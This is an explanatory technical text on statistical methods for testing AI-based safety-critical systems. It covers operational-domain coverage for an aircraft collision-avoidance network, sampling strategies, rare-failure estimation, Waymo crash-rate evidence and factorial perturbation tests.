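In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) aimed for the stricter goal of a test in every relevant cell. They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their climb or descent to avoid another aircraft. Neural networks are attractive here because systems of this family rely on precalculated tables of advice that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware.

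| Variable | Range | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possibilities | 9 |

These levels make 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues merged the nine kinds of previous advice into one level, reasoning that the advice does not describe the positions of the aircraft. They also assumed that the other aircraft stays at a constant altitude. These two changes left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

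They then used physics to remove encounters that could not end in a near collision, which they defined as a vertical gap under 100 feet. If the aircraft will be closest in $\tau$ seconds, the largest altitude difference, in feet, that still matters is

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\Big(1500,\ 100+\frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\Big)$$

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so a cell with a gap of 1,000 feet is excluded. At about 26 seconds or more, the limit allows the full range of gaps. The researchers also removed cells in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 of the original 192,000 cells, a reduction of 60 percent.

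The team checked these cells against 1.97 million recorded states from its earlier work. The states occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4 percent) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.6 percent). Each occupied cell held about 300 states on average, so the earlier scenarios, which were not designed for coverage, had mostly revisited the same conditions. The list of the 74,415 empty cells is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

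Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit supports this claim, provided the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft can climb or descend at full speed, they can close the vertical gap twice as fast, and the whole altitude range matters from about 13 seconds.

Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to defend. An aircraft 200 feet below another and descending is safe unless the network wrongly tells it to climb, and the tests are supposed to find wrong advice. Merging the nine kinds of previous advice causes a similar problem, because a cell counts as covered after a test with any one of them, even though the system uses the previous advice to choose its next advice. Setting variables aside produced by far the largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000.

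A single state is enough to cover a cell, but the researchers say this does not show correct behaviour there. One success in one trial shows only that the success rate is at least 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

The ranges for VerticalCAS were known in advance. When experts can't specify the conditions, perhaps because the variables depend on one another through the weather, engineers can try to infer them from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each recorded condition. It equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score for any condition $x$:

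$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If two recordings each contribute 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the derived ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that the region wrongly excludes at most a chosen share, such as 10 percent, of new genuine conditions. Isolated recordings get narrow bells and closely spaced ones get wider bells, so the region follows the data without spreading far into areas with no recordings. Engineers can also supply conditions known to lie outside the ODD, and the algorithm shrinks nearby bells until those conditions score close to zero.

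A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. Christensen and colleagues compared the hull with the new method on collision-avoidance data from which they had removed a region. The hull wrongly included 54.7 percent of the held-out points from that region. The new method included 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent when given examples of forbidden conditions.

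The method rejected points inside the known ODD much more often than it accepted points outside it. With 622,110 recorded states from a vertical collision-avoidance system and the 10 percent setting, over 99 percent of the validation points it accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59 percent of the points that were inside. For a horizontal system, it accepted 46 percent. The recorded states left large parts of the ODD uncovered.

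This makes the method a risky way to measure coverage, because a region drawn around the data is bound to look well covered by the same data. The runway company's derived ODD would leave out haze with the sun ahead. Christensen and colleagues warn that the region shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and they intend it to support expert judgement. A tester could use the region better by comparing it with the OD that the airline needs. Data still need to be collected for conditions that are in the OD but outside the derived region.

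### Attaching probabilities to the cells

The remaining step is to estimate how often each cell will occur in use. Wiesbrock does this with an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. In the main example, automatic train operation, a track is a series of parts, each with a length, curvature and direction, and each signal has a type, a state and a position beside the track. Dividing these properties into levels gives cells, as in the runway example, and a "probabilistically extended ontology" adds a probability to each cell.

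Nobody could enter so many probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the distribution of each variable by itself, which might come from weather records, and a rough description of how the variables depend on one another. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities from these inputs.

Suppose 10 percent of approaches face the sun and 20 percent are in haze. These figures alone allow the share with both to be anything from 0 to 10 percent. If sun and haze were independent, it would be 2 percent, but morning haze and a low sun often come together. Wiesbrock would express this as a function $F$ that gives the expected visibility level for each sun angle, and then choose the joint distribution $p$ that keeps as close to $F$ as possible:

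$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{a,b} d\big(b,F(a)\big)\,p(a,b)$$

Here $a$ is the level of sun angle, $b$ the level of visibility and $d$ the distance between two levels. The minimum runs only over distributions that keep the original 10 and 20 percent. If $F$ pairs facing the sun with haze and every other angle with clear air, the answer is the full 10 percent. Real weather doesn't follow such a pairing exactly, so Wiesbrock adds a noise setting, and raising it moves the answer towards 2 percent.

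An engineer's choice of noise can therefore change the weight of the most dangerous condition fivefold. Wiesbrock notes that users can check such parameters against measured correlations. A safety case would require this check.

The railway example shows that engineers can build and maintain a model of this kind, but not that the model makes test results more accurate. As evidence for accuracy, Wiesbrock refers to earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough probabilities worked better than combinatorial selection.

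### Does coverage mean anything without probabilities?

Wiesbrock argues that for AI systems the results of combinatorial testing are not valid without statistical information about the conditions of use. A network will always make some mistakes, and developers cannot correct one by finding and repairing a faulty line of code, so they learn little from a single failed test. They need to know the failure rate, which a wrong mix of tests distorts, as it did for the cats and dogs. Half of the four runway tests above are in haze and half face the sun, whatever the weather at the airport, so their average is not a useful estimate of how often the detector works.

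The usual defence is that combinatorial testing is meant to find faults, not estimate rates. It comes from conventional software, where a fault may appear only when two or three particular settings coincide, so it tests each such combination at least once. Stefani and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely conditions are for a similar reason, but admit that this can direct effort to conditions that hardly ever arise.

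Representative sampling, by contrast, can miss rare conditions. Suppose the runway detector is allowed to fail in at most 5 percent of approaches and its true failure rate is about 2.5 percent. With a 5 percent chance of each kind of wrong decision, Wiesbrock's formula for the sample size gives about 606 tests. A sample of that size would miss a condition that occurs in one approach in a thousand 55 percent of the time.

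The point about repair is also too strong. Developers can't fix a neural network by editing a faulty line of code, but if failures cluster in a cell, they can collect more training pictures for that cell or remove it from the ODD. They need repeated tests in the cell to tell a cluster from an isolated mistake.

An overall error rate can hide a weak subgroup, as one of Wiesbrock's examples shows. A train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, so if the groups are equally common, its overall rate roughly meets the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, which requires enough tests in every group, however rare.

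The same holds for the acceptable operating region, where each cell must meet the requirement by itself. How often a cell occurs does not affect whether it passes, although the pictures inside it should still be representative. Occurrence probabilities are needed only to estimate the overall risk. Testers can assess both individual cells and overall risk by choosing cells for coverage, testing each one repeatedly and then reweighting the results by how often each cell occurs.

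### A few variables and many pixels

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, but Daedalean's list describes it with only eight variables. Many different pictures therefore fall in the same cell, and the network can get one right and another wrong.

Suppose that in one of the runway cells the detector succeeds on 99 percent of dry runways and 40 percent of wet ones, and one runway in ten is wet. Its success rate in the cell is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 40, or 93.1 percent. The detector would probably succeed on a single test picture, and the cell would count as covered. With 100 pictures, it would fail on about seven, six of them showing wet runways. A tester who looked through the failures could notice this and add wetness to the variables.

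Wiesbrock's rule is to stop adding detail once the failure rate is about equal for all samples within a cell, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically. Every extra variable with two levels doubles the number of cells, so ten of them would turn the runway company's 45 cells into 46,080. Some influences on a network may also have no convenient name, such as a particular texture in the grass beside the runway.

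Researchers therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. One proposal that Wiesbrock lists is neuron coverage, by Pei and colleagues. It is the share of a network's units, or neurons, that at least one test activates above a set level. The measure is analogous to line coverage in ordinary software, which is the share of lines of code that the tests run.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A program can contain a faulty line that no test has run, but a few ordinary pictures can activate most of a network's neurons, and a wrong answer usually comes from a particular combination of activations. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, and their pictures looked less natural.

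## How much of the space random sampling covers

Testers who can't fill every cell can draw conditions at random instead. Ten thousand random tests give a close estimate of a network's average success rate, however many operating variables there are, but the tests can leave more than 99 percent of the cells empty.

### The error of an average

Monte Carlo sampling means estimating a quantity by averaging random draws. Suppose the runway company has a simulator that can show an approach under any conditions. It draws $n$ sets of conditions in the proportions expected in use, and records $z_i=1$ when the detector fails and 0 when it succeeds. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, each $z_i$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the estimate $\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum z_i$ has variance

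$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\,\theta(1-\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

The typical error is the square root of this variance, so it falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and halving it takes four times as many tests. The number of operating variables doesn't appear in the formula, so with a failure rate of 3.9 percent and 10,000 tests, the 95 percent interval is about ±0.4 percentage points whether the simulator varies three conditions or three hundred.

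The number of tests in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Four values for each of ten variables make $4^{10}$, or about a million, tests. For a smooth function of $d$ variables, the error of a simple grid falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of tests, so with ten variables it takes 32 times as many tests to halve the error. With more than four variables, the error falls faster with random sampling than with a grid.

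### Runs without a failure

Section one's example of 100 successes in a row generalises easily. If the detector's true failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want confidence $1-\alpha$ need this probability to be no more than $\alpha$:

$$(1-p)^n=\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}\ \text{ for }\alpha=0.05$$

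The approximation holds for small $p$, where $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$. To claim at 95 percent confidence that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 approaches, the company needs 29,956 tests without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 tests, and a plan that allows two needs about 63,000.

Good networks often fail such a test. A detector that fails once in 20,000 approaches is twice as good as required, but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a detector much more reliable than required or pay for a larger test that tolerates some failures.

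Very strict limits require an impractical number of trials. In Wiesbrock's train example, testing a limit of one missed person in 100 million takes 300 million failure-free trials for each group of people. Wiesbrock says labeling enough test data is usually very time-consuming and recommends generating test cases by simulation.

Even a very long test run can only bound the failure rate. Sifakis points out in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) that tests can refute a claim about all cases, but can prove one only if the system has no memory and few enough possible inputs to test them all.

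The expression $(1-p)^n$ also gives the probability that a random sample misses a region entirely, if $p$ is now the probability of landing in that region. For a region that turns up once in 10,000 approaches, 10,000 tests give

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

On average, one of the 10,000 tests lands in the region, but some samples contain two or three and over a third contain none. Even a test in the region may not reveal a failure. If the detector fails on 30 percent of the pictures in the region, the probability that 10,000 tests show no failure there is 74 percent.

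### Ten variables with five levels

Suppose the company describes its approaches with ten variables of five levels each. This makes $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ cells. It runs 10,000 simulated approaches and draws every level of every variable with equal probability. Any particular combination of $t$ variables turns up in a test with probability $5^{-t}$, so the expected t-way coverage, the share of such combinations that appear at least once, is

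$$E[C_t]=1-\left(1-5^{-t}\right)^{n}$$

| Variables in the combination | Number of combinations | Share covered by 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | practically 100% |
| 4 | 131,250 | practically 100% |
| 5 | 787,500 | 95.9% |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 47.3% |
| 7 | 9,375,000 | 12.0% |
| 10 (whole cells) | 9,765,625 | 0.1% |

If the detector fails whenever two particular conditions coincide, this failure will appear in about 400 of these tests. If six conditions must coincide, the chance of seeing the failure even once is slightly below 50%.

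Coverage grows slowly as tests are added. Filling half the cells takes about 6.8 million random tests, and filling every cell takes about 163 million on average, because near the end nearly every new test lands in a cell that already has one. Choosing the original 10,000 tests more carefully would barely change the bottom row, since 10,000 tests can fill at most 10,000 cells.

The figures in the top rows apply only if the levels are drawn equally often, and the levels don't occur equally often in real flights. If the rarest level of each variable occurs in 1 percent of approaches, and the variables are independent, two rare levels coincide on average once in 10,000 approaches. A sample of 10,000 approaches drawn in proportion to actual use then has a 37 percent chance of missing that pair. Drawing the levels equally often would cover the pair, but the company would then have to reweight the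 results to match actual use.

### Partition testing against random testing

Software engineers argued in the 1980s and 1990s over whether dividing the inputs into cells and testing each one, known as partition testing, finds more failures than random choice. Let cell $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of use and have failure rate $\theta_i$, so that $\theta=\sum w_i\theta_i$. The probabilities of finding at least one failure with $n$ random tests, or with $n_i$ tests in each cell, are

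$$P_{\text{random}}=1-(1-\theta)^n,\qquad P_{\text{partition}}=1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing in simulations with many different failure rates. Random testing did nearly as well and could be the better use of a budget because random tests are cheaper to produce. Many engineers found this hard to believe. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the comparison under other assumptions and found that partition testing had a substantial advantage only when some cells of the partition had much higher failure rates than others. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, then proved that partition testing can be better than, worse than or exactly as good as random testing.

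The runway detector can illustrate all three outcomes. Suppose it fails in 1 percent of approaches and the company divides its conditions into a small cell, with 2 percent of approaches, and a large one with 98 percent. It has 100 tests to spend. The table gives the probability of finding at least one failure:

| Where all the failures are | 100 random tests | 50 tests in each cell | 2 in the small cell, 98 in the large |
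|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell | 63% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| Large cell | 63% | 40% | 63% |

Running fifty tests in each cell is excellent if the company has guessed correctly where the detector struggles, but otherwise half the tests go to a rare condition that causes no trouble.

The last column is never worse than random testing. Its tests are in proportion to use, $n_i=nw_i$, and a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean:

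$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{nw_i}\le\Big(\sum_i w_i(1-\theta_i)\Big)^n=(1-\theta)^n$$

The left side is the probability that the divided tests find nothing, and the right side is the same probability for random tests. But the guarantee requires a whole number of tests in each cell, and with 100 tests, the share for a cell with one approach in 10,000 is one-hundredth of a test.

This debate was about finding a single failure. Testers will see one almost immediately in a detector that fails in 3.9 percent of approaches, so they care more about measuring the failure rate accurately. Dividing the conditions can help with that too.

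### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, testers divide the conditions into groups, called strata, sample each one separately and reweight the results by the known shares $w_i$, as in the forecasts for new operating domains. The estimate $\hat\theta$ then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\sum_i\frac{w_i^2\,\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}{n_i}$$

The variance is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $w_i\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}$, a rule called Neyman allocation. It puts extra tests where results vary most. For the runway detector, with 90 percent clear approaches, 10 percent hazy ones, and failure rates of 1 and 30 percent, 2,000 tests give:

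| Choice of tests | Hazy tests | 95% interval | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 200 | ±0.85 points | 78 |
| Stratified, in proportion to use | 200 | ±0.76 points | 78 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 677 | ±0.59 points | 216 |

Simple random sampling would need about 4,100 tests to match the last row's precision. The last row also supplies nearly three times as many failures for developers to study.

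Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so testers have to start from a guess or a small pilot test. If a bad guess leads them to run 1,900 hazy tests and only 100 clear ones, the interval is ±1.8 points, twice as wide as with random sampling. The shares $w_i$ must also match actual use, as in any reweighting.

### Latin hypercube and Sobol points

With ten variables, there are too many cells to treat each one as a stratum. Latin hypercube sampling stratifies every variable by itself. Testers cut each variable's range into $n$ slices of equal probability and choose $n$ points so that every slice of every variable contains exactly one. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, the value of variable $j$ in test $i$ is

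$$x_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j(i)-1+u_{ij}}{n}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is a random reordering of the numbers 1 to $n$, drawn separately for each variable, and $u_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Latin hypercube sampling removes most of the error that comes from the variables' separate effects. It works very well if haze adds a fixed amount to the failure rate and low sun adds another. It does little for failures that occur only when haze and low sun coincide, because five points cover all five levels of each variable but only 5 of the 25 pairs. With $n$ points, its variance is at most $n/(n-1)$ times that of random sampling, so even in the worst case it is hardly less accurate.

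Sobol points are a fixed sequence designed to fill the space evenly, with few clumps or gaps. Mathematicians measure the unevenness of $n$ points by their discrepancy $D_n$, roughly the largest difference between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the space. The error of an average then satisfies

$$|\text{error}|\le V\cdot D_n,\qquad D_n=O\!\left(\frac{(\ln n)^d}{n}\right)$$

where $V$ measures how much the function varies. For large $n$ this falls much faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but "large" can be very large. With ten variables and 10,000 points, $(\ln n)^{10}/n$ is about 440,000, so the formula gives no useful limit on a failure rate. Sobol points often do better in practice than this suggests, particularly when only a few variables matter and performance changes smoothly. A detector's output is pass or fail, however, and a jump along a slanting boundary can make $V$ infinite.

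A fixed set of points also provides no confidence interval, so testers can randomise the sequence several times and compare the averages. Both methods require control over the conditions, which testers have in a simulator but not during a season of ordinary flying.

### Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Stratification and even spacing do little for failures that happen once in a million approaches. Importance sampling draws conditions from a different distribution $g$, chosen to produce more failures, and corrects for this with weights:

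$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\frac{q(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Suppose a combination of haze, low sun and wet asphalt occurs once in 10,000 approaches under $q$, the distribution in use, and the detector fails in 40 percent of those approaches and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 4 in 100,000. The company draws half of 1,000 tests from this combination and half from $q$. It sees about 200 failures and weights each by the combination's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 200 × 0.0002/1,000, which equals the true rate, with a typical error of about 6 percent of that value. Plain random sampling would need over 6 million tests to be as accurate.

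The method can also give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose another combination, which nobody suspected, occurs once in 1,000 approaches and also causes failure 40 percent of the time. The true failure rate is now 44 in 100,000. Only about 500 of the 1,000 tests come from ordinary use, so there is an 82 percent chance that no test shows a failure from the unsuspected combination. In that case, the company reports a failure rate of about 4 in 100,000 with a small margin of error, when the true rate is eleven times higher.

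Multilevel splitting looks for the dangerous conditions step by step. It needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as the network gets closer to failing, such as the network's preference for the best wrong answer over the right one, with failure at $s\ge0$. Testers set rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ and break the small probability into larger ones:

$$P(s\ge0)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

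A tester might draw 1,000 inputs and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 sets the first level. The tester then copies the 100 inputs and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the current level. The best 100 of the new inputs set the next level. Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so six rounds reach a probability of one in a million.

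Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) brought this technique to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They estimated how often random changes to an input would make a network violate a requirement, even when violations were too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Splitting relies on a score to guide it towards failures. If failures occur in small regions surrounded by inputs that score as safe, the early rounds discard the failures along with the inputs around them, and the estimate is too low. The sampling can also get stuck around one kind of failure and miss another.

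### DeepSample

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) tested some of these ideas on a common practical problem. A company has tens of thousands of unlabeled pictures collected in operation but can label only 200. It wants to estimate the network's accuracy closely and to find mistakes it can use for retraining.

Testers can run the network on every picture before labeling any, which gives them clues about where it may be wrong. One clue is the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer. Others are how unusual its internal activity is compared with training, and how badly another network reconstructs the picture. Guerriero and colleagues used such clues to divide the pictures into strata, to make suspicious pictures more likely to be sampled, or both. They compared five new techniques with three existing ones, including simple random sampling, on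 nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They did 33,000 runs in total, with 30 repetitions and budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

The techniques differed most in the number of mistakes they found. With 200 labels and confidence as the clue, the averages for three image collections were:

| Technique | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
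| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Selection in proportion to suspicion | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST, an earlier adaptive technique | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The benefit depended heavily on the clue. For one steering network, selection by unusual internal activity found about 32 errors of 12.5 degrees or more, compared with 10 for random sampling. Selection by reconstruction error found only 11 or 12.

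Accuracy estimates improved only modestly. Guerriero and colleagues found that most of the techniques estimated accuracy about equally well, but DeepEST and a two-stage technique did worse. Stratified sampling ranked in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons, and simple random sampling in 12. Simple random sampling's error fell most consistently as the budget grew.

The two-stage technique shows how weighting can produce large errors. It samples more heavily from groups of suspicious pictures, then weights each mistake in inverse proportion to its group's chance of selection. In a sample of 200, a mistake from a group with an average chance adds half a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, while a confident mistake from a group with a hundredth of that chance adds 50 points. When the technique used the network's confidence to identify suspicious pictures, its error on two of the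 three digit networks was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

These classifiers were wrong on 5 to 43 percent of pictures, so the experiment shows little about failures that occur once in 10,000. The techniques also choose only from pictures that somebody has already taken, so they couldn't have revealed that the runway company was missing pictures of approaches into the sun in haze.

### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

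Road deaths are hard to measure by random sampling because they are so rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. If each mile counts as one test, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that the cars' death rate is below the benchmark. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

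Cars that sometimes crash need more miles. To show that their death rate $\lambda$ is below the human rate $\lambda_0$, with false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and a probability $1-\beta$ of detecting a real improvement, they need approximately

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

where the $z$ values come from the normal distribution (1.645 and 0.842 for 95 and 80 percent).

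| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, detected 80% of the time | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove autonomous cars were safe through test driving before selling them. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

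Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, gives a slightly higher US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the zero-failure distance to 250 million miles. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which raises the distance to 300 million. Koopman adds that newer cars are much safer than the average car on the road. If Waymo's cars should be compared with new cars, the required distance is even longer.

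These distances apply only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the 250 million miles to about 395 million. Waymo's published results don't settle the question, because they count deaths together with serious injuries. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With only three events, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

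An effect this large also makes Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles look too pessimistic, since it assumes that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers. If the cars caused 80 percent fewer deaths, the test would require about 580 million miles and allow up to two deaths, according to an exact calculation with the 2013 benchmark. That is roughly twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, and most of the required miles would still come after the cars had entered public service.

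Injuries are common enough to give a clear answer already. Waymo counts 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than its human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found a similar reduction in older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68 percent figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

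How the comparison is made can now affect the results more than chance does. Companies must report much more minor incidents than most drivers report, so IIHS had to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22 percent of the 736 incidents. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. It also weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive, which is necessary because human crash rates vary by area. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless fleet in San Francisco that moved into busier areas when it went from early testing to commercial service. The human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30 percent above the county average.

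The results again vary widely around the average, both by crash type and by city. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. In Waymo's 2026 figures, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 15 instead of an expected 404. The reduction for rear-end crashes was 48 percent. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had little data.

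No other company can yet make a comparable claim. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, but US rules require operators of driverless cars to report only crashes, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The zero-failure formula also assumes that every mile tests the same system in the conditions of interest. Waymo's miles come from successive versions of its software and from a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' observation that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles contain almost no tests of driving on snowy roads.

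## Varying the input on purpose

A tester who needs evidence about snow can deliberately drive in it or add it to existing pictures, rather than wait for it to fall during ordinary driving. A factor is a condition that the tester sets. If only the factor changes between two sets of tests, any difference in the results beyond chance comes from that factor. A random sample of ordinary use rarely allows that conclusion, because haze, low sun and quiet morning traffic tend to occur together.

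### From a factor to a curve

The runway company wants to know how much haze its detector can tolerate. It takes 500 clear pictures, each from a separate approach, and makes five versions of every one, with visibility from 20 km down to the 5 km limit of the ODD. The standard formula for haze mixes the clear colour $J$ of each pixel with the brightness $A$ of the haze itself:

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-3.9\,d/V}$$

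Here $d$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and $V$ is the visibility. A runway 5 km away keeps 38 percent of its contrast when visibility is 20 km and 2 percent when visibility is 5 km. Grass 500 m from the camera keeps 68 percent even in the thickest haze, so a filter that greys the whole picture evenly would be wrong.

The company must also decide the correct answer for each version. Haze doesn't move the runway, so the original labels still give its position. But at 2 percent contrast even a person could hardly see the runway, so the company must decide beforehand whether "no runway found" counts as a failure. It counts as one if the aircraft has to land using this detector alone.

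Invented results might look like this:

| Simulated visibility | Runways found, of 500 | Success rate | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 495 | 99% | 97.9% |
| 15 km | 490 | 98% | 96.6% |
| 10 km | 480 | 96% | 94.2% |
| 7 km | 390 | 78% | 74.7% |
| 5 km | 300 | 60% | 56.3% |

If the requirement is 95 percent, the detector has passed at 15 km and above. At 10 km it probably meets the requirement, but 500 pictures are too few to show it. The five versions of a picture share a runway and a camera position, so the table contains 500 independent approaches, not 2,500.

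Choosing which factors to vary is harder than the arithmetic. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) proposes covering most of the disturbances found in real use, dropping those that barely affect a network, and avoiding overlap so that one weakness doesn't count twice. The second rule excludes JPEG compression, on which a standard network had a robustness score above 0.97, but keeps Gaussian noise, on which it scored 0.81. Dropping harmless factors is sensible when comparing networks. When deciding whether to accept a network, however, it is useful to know that a factor is harmless, and a factor that is harmless alone may still do damage when combined with others.

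The best-known set of such sweeps is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the ImageNet validation pictures at five severities each. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, they added up the error rates $E$ over the severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

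$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

ResNet-50 made 45 percent fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (error rates of 23.9 and 43.5 percent), but on average only 23 percent fewer on corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

A score that averages results from mild and thick fog is of little use for setting an operating limit. The label "severity 3" also doesn't correspond to any visibility in kilometres. Testers need a separate error rate for each level of fog, on a scale that a pilot or a weather station can measure.

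### One factor at a time, or several together

Suppose the company retrains the detector on hazy pictures and then tests haze and a low sun ahead, with 100 approaches per combination:

| | Sun high or behind | Low sun ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 98% |
| Haze | 97% | 60% |

A one-factor sweep starts from the easy case and changes one condition at a time. It would show that haze lowers the rate by 2 points and low sun by 1, which suggests a rate of 96 percent with both. The actual rate with both is 60 percent, but the sweep would miss this because it does not test the two conditions together.

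A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels. It can therefore measure the interaction, the part of the result that the separate effects don't explain:

$$I=p_{\text{both}}-p_{\text{haze}}-p_{\text{sun}}+p_{\text{neither}}=60-97-98+99=-36\ \text{points}$$

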